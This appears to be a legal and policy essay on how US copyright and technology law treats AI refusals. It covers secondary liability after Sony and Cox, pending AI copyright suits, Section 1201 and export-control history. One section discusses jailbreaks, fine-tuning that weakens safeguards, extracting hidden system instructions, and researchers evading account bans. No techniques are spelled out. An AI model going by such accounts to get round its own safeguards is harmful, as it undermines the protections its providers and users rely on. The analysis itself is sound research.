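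A hosted model is also easy to change. Sony could not alter the recorders already in people's homes, so an injunction would have had to stop sales or make Sony redesign new machines. A judge could order an AI provider to block particular copyrighted characters and leave the rest of the service running. One of the better arguments for Sony, that a remedy for the studios would have deprived everyone else of a useful machine, is therefore weaker when applied to a hosted model. Some of the problem remains, because a filter for characters may also block parody and criticism.

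Sony made the same amount from a recorder whether its owner taped one programme or a thousand. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* contrasts that era's private copying with AI services that can distribute work worldwide and make money from it. Midjourney sells subscriptions, while companies that let developers build on their models usually charge by the amount of text or the number of images, so they earn a little from each infringing answer. But vicarious liability requires a direct financial benefit from the infringement, and the music companies could not show that Cox got one from its flat fees. A usage charge makes that link easier to argue, and it would be easier still if customers had signed up because they wanted the studios' characters.

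### Decisions since the Cox ruling

The Cox ruling of March 2026 quickly ended claims based mainly on what an AI provider knew. In June, the Times abandoned its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). On August 6, Stein dismissed with prejudice the news organizations' contributory claims over users' infringement, so they cannot bring them again. The technology publisher Ziff Davis, which had also sued OpenAI, gave up a similar claim but kept the right to revive the part about newer models such as o3 and GPT-5.

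The Times tried to save part of the argument by applying it to Microsoft. It wanted to allege that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it to train models on copyrighted work. This looks like an attempt to meet the Supreme Court's requirement of a service tailored to infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reported that Stein refused because the newspapers had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. That reason is largely procedural, so the theory may return in another case.

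A suit against Meta that was not about generative AI shows the same pattern. The publishers of 243 songs, many of them recorded by Eminem, said that Meta had stored unauthorized copies in the music libraries of its social networks. The judge kept that direct claim and dismissed every claim that Meta was liable for its users' actions, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

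Several other claims about users have survived, but all at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to infringement. The strongest is against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI, which it marketed as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. say that MiniMax advertised with generated pictures of their superheroes on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram, paid Instagram users to do the same, and continued after the studios sent it a letter of complaint.

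On May 22, 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. He held that the advertising was enough to support a claim of inducement, the basis for liability that the Supreme Court used in Grokster and kept in Cox. He also let the direct claims proceed. To support those claims, the studios' lawyers had prompted Hailuo and got "near perfect likenesses" of characters. This is evidence of what the service can do, but only weak evidence of what its customers usually ask for. Evidence of capability helped the seller in the Betamax case, because Sony only had to show that its recorder was capable of lawful use, but on a direct claim Hailuo's many lawful uses would not excuse an infringing picture.

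The result in Nazemian v. NVIDIA, decided on May 5, 2026, depended on whether the court considered the whole product or only part of it. NVIDIA offers a software toolkit for building language models. Several authors said the toolkit included scripts, or small automated programs, for downloading a text collection called The Pile, which they said contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA answered that its toolkit was a general-purpose product like Cox's internet service. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the judge considered the scripts alone and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. The authors still have to prove what the scripts were for and what The Pile contained.

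Judging a product's parts separately could matter well beyond NVIDIA. Almost any general AI model has substantial lawful uses, but a company might also sell an add-on that only imitates one studio's characters. If courts judged the two separately, the Betamax test would protect the model but not the add-on. This approach could also go too far, because many products have a function that looks bad in isolation. Sony's recorder, for example, had a pause button that owners used to avoid recording advertisements.

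The ruling hardest to reconcile with Cox came six days after it. A company owned by the photographer Michael Grecco had sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 notices about copies of his pictures, and alleged that Twitter did nothing. The judge let all three of its copyright theories proceed, and distinguished Cox in a footnote on the ground that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit infer that the Cox ruling does not protect a company that is wilfully blind to specific infringements. That result may be fair, but it fits poorly with the rule Justice Thomas wrote, because ignoring a notice does not encourage anyone to infringe, and Twitter has lawful uses. The decision may not survive an appeal on the contributory claim, though it could still be right on the others.

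In July 2026, Midjourney invoked the Cox ruling in a motion for judgment on the contributory claim without a trial, arguing that there was no evidence it had encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The studios replied in August that their complaints contained many allegations about Midjourney's intent and that its motion did not address vicarious liability, according to *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (MLex, 2026). Midjourney answered that the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, and that the studios were relying on inferences and other people's actions.

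PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) listed the motion as still pending on October 17. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, it will have to defend the direct claims. It has already agreed to copy all the images and videos used to train several generations of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control.

### Refusals as evidence

When an AI provider blocks some requests, its opponents can use that against it. Disney and Universal say that Midjourney restricts other types of content but not copies of their characters, according to JD Supra. That argument could help them show two things, one more strongly than the other.

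Midjourney already screens prompts and pictures, which is fairly good evidence of control. Vicarious liability depends partly on the right and ability to supervise, and the company can hardly say it has no means of supervising. It could still answer that a filter for one kind of content is not much use against another. Blocking a famous character by name is easy, but users can describe the character without naming it, and no filter can easily tell a parody from a copy.

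The gap in Midjourney's filters is weaker evidence of intent, because under Grokster a missing filter counts only alongside other evidence, such as advertisements like MiniMax's. The studios can still argue that a company that blocks one thing and not another has made a choice.

Refusals can also suggest that a provider knew about infringement. The best example is the suit that Concord and other music publishers brought against Anthropic over song lyrics. In January 2025, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and to apply them to new models, and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement. Two months later she dismissed the claims about users, because the publishers had said only that unidentified people might ask for lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She also refused an injunction, which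 she considered too broad and unnecessary.

After the publishers rewrote their complaint, Lee restored the claims on October 6, 2025. She found it plausible that Anthropic knew people were using its model to produce lyrics, as Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reported. Under a test based on knowledge, a guardrail can be evidence against the company that built it, because it suggests the company expected the requests it blocks. A company without a guardrail would probably not have been safe either, since in a newer suit the publishers accused Anthropic of having "refused to take reasonable steps" to prevent infringement by users.

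The Cox ruling removed most of this difficulty, because the knowledge implied by a guardrail is no longer enough for contributory liability. The publishers permanently gave up both secondary claims in the older suit. They later withdrew the vicarious claim in the newer suit without prejudice, so they could bring it again, according to AI Musicpreneur.

A filter can also affect which records a court wants to see. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs of its models' output from before it added a filter against reciting books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The older logs are presumably useful to the authors and newspapers because they show what users received without the filter. Adding the filter may reduce OpenAI's liability for later output, but it doesn't reduce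 its liability for earlier output.

To avoid punishing companies for improving their products, a federal rule of evidence bars plaintiffs from using a safeguard added after an injury to prove that the company was at fault or that the product was defective. But if the company denies that it had control, or that a precaution was feasible, the plaintiff may use the later safeguard to prove otherwise. This exception could well matter for AI filters, because a copyright owner must prove control to establish vicarious liability.

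However, Cox's efforts to discourage infringement counted in its favour at the Supreme Court, while the judge in Grecco's case held Twitter's alleged inaction against it. Refusals therefore probably help an AI provider defend against contributory liability, though no court has said that it must have them. They may increase its risk of vicarious liability by suggesting that it controls the system, but the added risk seems modest for a hosted model, whose provider would have trouble denying control even if the model never refused anything.

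### Claims of defective design

Under copyright law, the question is whether a company contributed to somebody else's infringement. People who say that a chatbot harmed them claim instead that the product itself was dangerous, since there is often no other wrongdoer. In many states, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. A missing refusal can therefore be the main issue in such a case, whereas in a copyright case it only adds to other evidence.

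In the best-known early ruling, a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of a lawsuit against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. That distinction will be difficult to apply to refusals, which are a design feature meant to control what the system expresses. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

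In October 2026, eight states also sued OpenAI over harms that they say ChatGPT caused its users, according to an NBC News headline listed in the Open Research Blog's *October Copyright Reads (2026)* (2026). The Betamax and Cox rulings give OpenAI little help against a claim of defective design, since both interpret copyright law. They may be somewhat more useful by analogy if the victim of a cyberattack sues the company whose model the attacker used. The harm would then result from a criminal's use of the model, and the court would again have to decide how far a company is responsible for what its customers do.

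## Laws that built restrictions into products and forbade removing them

The Betamax ruling let Sony sell a recorder without copy controls, but Congress could still require them. It did so for digital audio recorders in 1992 and, through the DMCA, for most analogue video recorders in 1998. Section 1201 of the DMCA also forbids people to break the digital locks that copyright owners choose to use. AI refusals are also restrictions inside a product that some users try to get round, which raises the question of whether either kind of law covers them.

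### Copy controls that Congress required

Each generation of cassette copies has more hiss than the last, but digital copies lose almost no quality, however many generations people make. This worried the record companies, so in the *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* Congress required digital audio recorders for consumers to include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. The system relies on codes in the recording that indicate whether it is under copyright and whether it is an original or a copy. It lets people make any number of copies from an original, but no copies of those copies. The Act also bans devices and services whose primary purpose or effect is to get round the system.

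The Act also requires manufacturers to pay a royalty of 2% of the wholesale price of each recorder, normally between $1 and $8, and 3% of the price of blank discs and tapes. Two-thirds of the money goes to record companies and performers, and the rest to songwriters and music publishers. In return, the Act bars infringement suits over the sale of these recorders and over consumers' noncommercial use of them to record music. Justice Blackmun had suggested a royalty or a technical restriction in his Betamax dissent. Congress imposed both on these manufacturers, but gave them firmer protection than Sony had won in court.

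The Act soon failed to cover most digital copying because it regulated a particular type of machine. In 1998 the record companies sued Diamond Multimedia, whose portable Rio player held about an hour of music in the MP3 format and had no serial copy control. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, ruled that the Rio was not a digital audio recorder under the Act. It copied only from computer hard drives, and the Act's definition of a musical recording excludes objects that also hold computer programs. Computers themselves were exempt because recording music is not their primary purpose. The trial judge had warned that anyone could evade the Act by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true but said Congress had apparently intended the loophole.

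The required system would have done little for the record companies in the Rio's case. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, and the system treats uncoded music as an original that people may copy freely. The Rio could not send its files to any other device, so it allowed less copying than the system would have. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *I'm in Love With My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device*, a court later relied on the Rio decision when it held that hard drives in cars were also outside the Act.

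Congress returned to video recorders in the DMCA. Section 1201(k), which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, bans making or selling an ordinary VHS recorder in the United States unless it responds to a copy-control signal. The copyright owner adds this signal to a tape or transmission, and it spoils copies by interfering with the recorder's automatic picture adjustment. The rule took effect in 2000, when the Betamax format had nearly disappeared from American shops. It covers Beta recorders only if Americans buy 1,000 of them in a calendar year.

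The same clause limits how copyright owners may use the signal. They may use it to protect prerecorded tapes and pay-per-view programmes, and to stop people copying a recording of a subscription channel. They may not use it to stop viewers from recording free broadcasts. Congress therefore required a restriction but preserved the time-shifting that the Supreme Court had approved in 1984. AI providers generally have no comparable duty to allow lawful uses.

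Apart from these recorders, the DMCA leaves product design to manufacturers. Under section 1201(c)(3), makers of consumer electronics, telecommunications and computing products do not have to design them to respond to any particular protection measure. A company can sell a computer that ignores a copy-control signal, as long as the computer is not a tool for circumventing copy protection. Section 1201 also leaves contributory and vicarious liability unchanged, so it did not overrule the Betamax decision.

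The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, then tried to impose a design requirement without a new law. In November 2003 it ordered that digital television receivers made from July 2005 recognize the "broadcast flag", a code in a broadcast that stops the receiver from redistributing the programme. Studios and broadcasters had warned that their most valuable programmes would otherwise move to pay television. The FCC conceded that widespread redistribution was "not imminent" but wanted to act before it happened. Two commissioners dissented in part because broadcasters could put the flag on material in the public domain, which anyone may copy.

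Libraries and consumer groups challenged the order. One of their witnesses, a librarian at North Carolina State University, was helping a professor put short clips of a Spanish-language television show online for distance-learning students. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, but the flag would probably have prevented it. The judges struck down the order in 2005 because Congress had given the FCC authority over receivers only while they were receiving a broadcast, and the flag took effect afterwards (*American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, FindLaw). They did not decide whether the flag conflicted with copyright law. Their ruling limits what a regulator can require on its own authority, but Congress could still have required the flag by statute.

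### What Section 1201 forbids

For most products, Section 1201 lets the copyright owner choose the lock and punishes people who break it. The lock may be an access control, which people can get past only with something the owner has authorized, such as a password or a decryption key. It may also be a copy control, which limits what people can do with a work once they have access to it. The law distinguishes between breaking a lock and trafficking in tools for breaking locks, which includes making, selling or giving away the tools.

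| Type of lock | Breaking it | Trafficking in tools to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, such as the password on a music streaming service | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Copy control, such as a measure that blocks duplication | Not forbidden, but the copying that follows may infringe copyright | Forbidden |

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives a streaming password as an example of an access control. According to a brief by the AI music company Suno, Congress chose not to ban breaking copy controls because some copying is fair use. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201*, which opposes a broad reading of the law, explains that the distinction matters to Suno because record companies accuse it of getting round YouTube's protections to collect songs for training. Suno says those protections are only copy controls. In an earlier case about Yout,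 a service for downloading audio from YouTube, a trial judge treated them as access controls. Many measures limit both access and copying, so courts may find them hard to classify.

A tool violates the trafficking ban if its maker designed it primarily to break locks, it has only limited commercially significant use for anything else, or its seller markets it for breaking locks. This is much stricter than the Betamax test. A program whose main function is to unlock films can be illegal even if most of its users own the discs and want to make lawful copies.

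A lawful purpose is often no defence to breaking an access control, because Section 1201 treats the breaking as a separate offence from whatever the person does next. Fair use remains a defence to infringement, but the statute does not list it as a defence to circumvention, the legal term for getting round a lock. The statute's permanent exceptions are narrow. A library may break a lock to decide whether to buy a work, but not to lend it. A programmer may do so to make one program work with another. Encryption researchers must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, and security testers need authorization from the computer's owner or operator. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt other uses, but only from the ban on breaking access controls. Selling a tool for breaking them remains illegal, even if the buyer has an exemption.

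The best-known test of the law concerned DVDs. The film studios encrypted their discs and licensed the decryption keys only to manufacturers that agreed to stop their players from sending films to a recording device. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player and wrote a program called DeCSS that unlocked the discs. Johansen apparently wanted to watch DVDs on a computer running Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put the program on his website with an article about it. The studios sued Corley in January 2000. They did not need to show that he had copied a film.

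In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order barring Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The judges agreed that computer code is speech, but held that Congress could restrict this code because of what it did when someone ran it. Corley's publication, 2600 Magazine, had objected in its brief that the law would stop even "lawful purchasers of DVDs or legitimate fair users" from using unlicensed equipment. The court answered that buying a disc gives a person permission to watch it but not to decrypt it. It added that fair use does not guarantee the most convenient way of copying, since a critic could get a clip by filming the screen.

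Section 1201 could therefore have much the same effect as a design requirement. No law required the maker of a DVD player to prevent copying, but a maker without the studios' licence risked a lawsuit for selling a tool that broke their encryption. The studios used the licence to decide how players would work.

Two appeals courts set limits in 2004, when companies tried to use Section 1201 against competitors that had nothing to do with piracy. Chamberlain made garage-door openers that used a changing code, and Skylink sold a replacement remote that worked with them. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink because Chamberlain's customers were entitled to use the software in the openers they had bought. It said a Section 1201 claim requires a reasonable connection between the access and copyright infringement. In Lexmark v. Static Control, a printer company objected to chips that let other companies'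 toner cartridges work in its printers. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that Lexmark's authentication system did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who owned the printer could read the program directly from its memory.

In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, declined to follow Chamberlain in a case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, and required no connection with infringement. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, so a user whom either company sued there could not rely on Chamberlain. The Lexmark argument would be more useful, since it concerns whether a measure is an access control.

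### Pressure on researchers

Even an unsuccessful legal threat can delay or deter research. In 2000 a music industry group challenged the public to defeat several technologies for marking and protecting digital songs. A team that included Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had testified in the DVD case, defeated most of them and planned to present a paper in April 2001. The group warned Felten in a letter that publication could expose the researchers to legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper. After the researchers asked a court to declare that they had a right to publish, the industry said it had never intended to sue. They presented their results in August, and the judge later dismissed the case because no dispute remained.

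In July 2001, FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk on e-book security at a conference in Las Vegas and before he could fly home. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books. Some buyers wanted it so that they could make backups or have a computer read the text aloud. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail and could not return to Russia until December. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him in return for his testimony, and a jury acquitted ElcomSoft in 2002. Neither man lost in court, but both cases probably made other researchers more careful, though two famous cases are not enough to show how much research people abandoned.

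### Whether getting round a refusal breaks Section 1201

Researchers who test AI models often have to provoke the answers the provider wants to prevent. A petitioner named Weiss asked the Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" in general, including discrimination, infringement and harmful output. The Justice Department also called for legal protection for such research. Film and music companies and the organizations that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption opposed the exemption. They argued that it was too broad and that its supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break.

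In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended denying the proposed exemption for AI security research. She narrowed the request to hosted models because the supporters' evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. She thought the research was valuable and likely noninfringing, but found that Section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers, so an exemption would not help them. The Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced that the Librarian of Congress had adopted her recommendations in full. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office says the denial was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within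 the scope of 1201".

The Register considered three practices and concluded that none of them was likely to violate the section:

- **Opening a new account after a suspension.** A login system is a typical access control, and hacking it could break the law. But most trial courts have held that someone who enters valid credentials does not circumvent anything, even without permission to use them.
- **Working around limits on the number of requests.** Such a limit does not require a password or anything similar. It only requires users to slow down, and researchers who add delays between requests are complying with it.
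- **Getting round a model's safeguards, either with jailbreaks or by training it further.** The safeguards do not control access to a copyrighted work, and the system handles a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

The last finding covered filters that check requests and answers, hidden instructions that the provider adds to a user's prompt, and the training that makes a model decline. The Register reasoned that an access control grants access when someone supplies the right information or follows the right process. Refusals don't work this way, because the user already has access to the system and a "near infinite variety of prompts" will get an answer. This resembles the reasoning in Lexmark, where people had another way to reach the program. The Register also cited research showing that even harmless further training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so they are unlikely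 to count as an effective access control.

It was also unclear which copyrighted work the safeguards protected. No court had settled whether copyright covers an AI model, and users of a hosted model may never access the model itself, because other programs pass their requests to it and return the answers. The encryption on a DVD protects a film that the studio owns, but most refusals protect no such work.

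The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with most of this but supported an exemption. It gave the example of a researcher who gets a model to reveal instructions it has been trained to keep secret. Someone wrote those instructions, so in this case the refusal does block access to a work that copyright may protect. The Register was not persuaded, but this is the best case for applying Section 1201 to a jailbreak.

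Refusals that protect other people's copyrighted works might count as copy controls. The Register did not have to decide this question because the three-yearly procedure concerns only access controls. The definition of a copy control covers any measure that ordinarily "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits" the exercise of a copyright owner's rights, and does not mention a key or a process. A filter that stops a model from reproducing song lyrics, like the one in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, arguably fits that definition. A user who got round it would not violate Section 1201, though the copying might still be infringement. Someone who sold a tool designed to get round it might be liable for trafficking.

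The law may protect trusted access programmes more than it protects ordinary refusals. Vetted users log in to reach the less restricted model, so an intruder who hacked the login system could violate Section 1201. Someone who borrowed a vetted colleague's password probably would not violate it, under the Register's reasoning.

The Register's recommendation is an agency's opinion based on what she called a limited record, and a judge could disagree with it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the clarification because researchers can cite it if a company threatens them, but stressed that it is not an exemption. The clarification does not protect people who break encryption to study an AI system, and does not cover the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Register argued against a precautionary exemption because it might imply that researchers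 without one were breaking the law.

She was probably right that providers' control over accounts hinders this research more than copyright law does. One team had to limit its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions. Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was documenting how closely its pictures resembled film stills, and kept his subscription fees. He opened new accounts and finished the project. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing open-weight models on their own computers, but the results may not apply to the hosted models most people use.

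The Register also noted that nobody had given an example of AI research abandoned for fear of Section 1201. Researchers seldom publish accounts of studies they never began, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence than it sounds. The NTIA gave more weight to academics who said that the law deterred them, and pointed out that Section 1201 can carry heavier penalties than breaking a company's terms.

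### Whether companies can enforce their usage terms

Even if Section 1201 does not forbid jailbreaks, the provider's usage terms do. But Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. They found that AI companies had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order against a user who broke the terms.

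A software licence can normally set conditions on use because the company owns the copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that this does not carry over well to AI. Copyright probably does not cover most of what a model produces, and may not cover the numbers that make up the model, which a court could regard as purely functional. AI companies generally do not claim to own their models' output, and some assign any rights in it to the user, so it is unclear what they are licensing.

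A company might sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would give a company much the same control as a copyright. Henderson and Lemley think this could defeat many claims over AI terms, though the outcome may depend on the court and the term. They expect bans on building competing models to fare worse than rules against harmful use. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, which is a particular problem once copies of an open-weight model are circulating. Henderson and Lemley see little help for companies in the DMCA or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

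Companies and lawmakers sometimes treat usage terms as a safeguard. When the NTIA asked about the risks of openly available models in 2024, Meta cited its Llama 2 policy, which prohibits certain high-risk uses. California's AI Transparency Act requires some terms of this kind. Henderson and Lemley concede that companies have few other tools once someone can modify a model, and that no filter can reliably block a phishing email that looks identical to an innocent one. They would still prefer legislatures to define and forbid harmful uses, because private terms can also discourage honest research and suppress competition. Their argument is a prediction about cases that nobody had brought, so a court could prove them wrong.

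AI refusals resemble digital locks in that both prevent people from using a product in ways its supplier has ruled out, but the legal comparison mostly fails. A teenager and two acquaintances broke the weak encryption on DVDs, and the studios then used Section 1201 to pursue the people who distributed the decryption tool. When a jailbreak defeats a refusal, a hosted provider mostly has to rely on improving its safeguards and closing accounts. It can close an account without proving that it owns a copyright, and for most users losing the account is the penalty that matters most.

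## US export controls on encryption, 1970s to 2000

The US government used export licences to decide who could use strong encryption exported from the US. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, advised on whether to grant the licences. When an AI provider closes an account, the provider itself decides who may use its product.

The licensing requirement came from arms law. The State Department's munitions list covered cryptographic equipment and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", along with tanks, gun carriers and body armour. The most thorough account of how this worked is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a 16-member committee, 13 of whose members had security clearances. According to the committee, the controls were meant to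 delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see what companies were building, since every applicant had to explain its product. Senior intelligence officials accepted that intercepting messages would become harder in the long run whatever they did, so it would be unfair to call the controls a failure just because encryption eventually spread.

### The NSA and the universities

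The NSA had a near-monopoly on American cryptography until the 1970s, when university researchers made several major advances. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing unofficially, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a talk by Martin Hellman's group at Stanford could break the export laws. The controls covered technical information as well as products, and foreigners might be in the audience. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead.

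The NSA imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and later lifted it. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, applied to the National Science Foundation for a research grant. The NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified work on cryptography, which would have let it review every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund such work.

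The dispute ended in a compromise. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group, which recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The arrangement began in 1980 as a two-year experiment and was still in effect in 1996. The National Research Council reported that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. Vermeer considers this the most successful part of the episode, because officials and academics had agreed on what the agency could reasonably ask for. However, voluntary schemes tend to produce few complaints, since anyone who dislikes them can stay out. The State Department's licensing rules were mandatory, and in the 1990s several academics said those rules had led them to hold back work or had got them into trouble.

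### What a 40-bit key gave up

In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on an easier way to export mass-market software. A program could leave the munitions list if it used one of two approved encryption methods with a 40-bit key. The program also had to stop users from changing the encryption, and the vendor had to encrypt some test data correctly for the State Department. The committee could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

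A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. If the encryption method has no weakness to exploit, an attacker has to try one key after another. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so searching all its values takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, broke the 40-bit encryption on a fictitious order sent to Netscape's online shop. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same thing, also in eight days, with one $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long that machine would need to try every key. On average, an attacker finds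 the right one about halfway through.

| Key length | Where it was used | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Mass-market software for export | 15 days |
| 56 bits | Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard for unclassified data | About 2,750 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip | About 46 billion years |
| 128 bits | Netscape's boxed browser for the US and Canada | About 13 trillion trillion years |

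These times shrink as computers improve. The committee assumed that computing speed doubled every 18 months, so each extra bit protects a key for about 18 months longer against an attacker with a fixed budget, and 16 extra bits protect it for about 24 years longer. An attacker with more money can break the key sooner. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in less than three days with a purpose-built machine that cost under $250,000.

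The limit applied only to exports, but it weakened products in the United States too. Netscape's boxed browser offered 128-bit encryption, while the version on its website had to be weaker because people abroad could download it. Far more Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Other companies sold one weak version everywhere because marketing and supporting two would have cost too much. Some export-grade encryption stayed in internet software and caused security flaws about two decades later.

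The government generally let banks and American companies' foreign subsidiaries have stronger encryption than other customers. The practice for subsidiaries was informal, and a vendor often could not find out in advance whether a foreign buyer counted as American-controlled. One multinational had trouble getting encryption approved for its customer support offices in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files there, and encryption would have reduced the damage.

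### PGP and the Clipper chip

Export licensing was designed for sellers shipping products to buyers. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote and gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted email with keys much longer than 40 bits. Copies soon spread over the internet and abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible export violation and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then the investigation could have done little to contain PGP, because anyone who had a copy could make more. The controls also did not cover printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition to produce working software.

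The Clipper chip was the government's attempt to allow strong encryption that it could still read. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone, the first marketed by a major corporation. Officials feared a mass market in telephones that the police could not tap even with legal authority. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced plans for the chip, which used Skipjack, a classified encryption method from the NSA. The government would keep a key for each chip, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authorization could obtain both parts.

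Almost everyone who sent written comments on the Clipper chip proposal opposed it. The government still adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994, and AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few private customers wanted one. That year Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that users could defeat the feature that gave investigators access. The Clinton administration promised not to restrict encryption inside the country, according to *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, so people who distrusted Clipper could buy something else. The National Research Council committee doubted that banning other products would work, since users could encrypt their data before it reached a Clipper device.

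The Clipper chip was more like account monitoring than an AI refusal. It would have encrypted any conversation, including one between criminals, and investigators would have dealt with misuse afterwards. This approach spares lawful users from mistaken blocks, but they have to trust whoever holds the decryption keys.

### Source code as speech

Three Americans challenged the controls in court under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. All three wanted to distribute source code, the text that programmers write and that a computer must translate before it can run the program.

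Philip Karn asked the State Department in February 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption methods. The department said the book did not need a licence. Karn then asked about a diskette with the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Philip Karn, who had challenged export restrictions on a diskette of encryption source code. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech. He reasoned that the government was restricting the diskette because it would help foreign intelligence targets hide their messages, not because of any ideas in the code. Karn said the same code was already available abroad, but Richey treated this as a disagreement with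 the President's foreign policy and refused to examine it.

Karn had conceded that the code took more time and effort to use from the book than from the diskette, and Richey thought this justified treating the two differently. AI providers rely on similar reasoning when they refuse to assemble information that a determined person could find elsewhere. This argument is sensible if the extra effort stops people, but Richey did not ask the government to show that it would.

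Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short output of fixed length. Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. The State Department told Bernstein that he could not export the program, an English description of it or his academic paper without a licence. The department cleared the paper only after he sued.

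In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as economists use graphs. The regulations therefore required scientists to get permission before publishing, which courts rarely allow. They also gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not challenge the decision in court. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code for what it does and few can read it.

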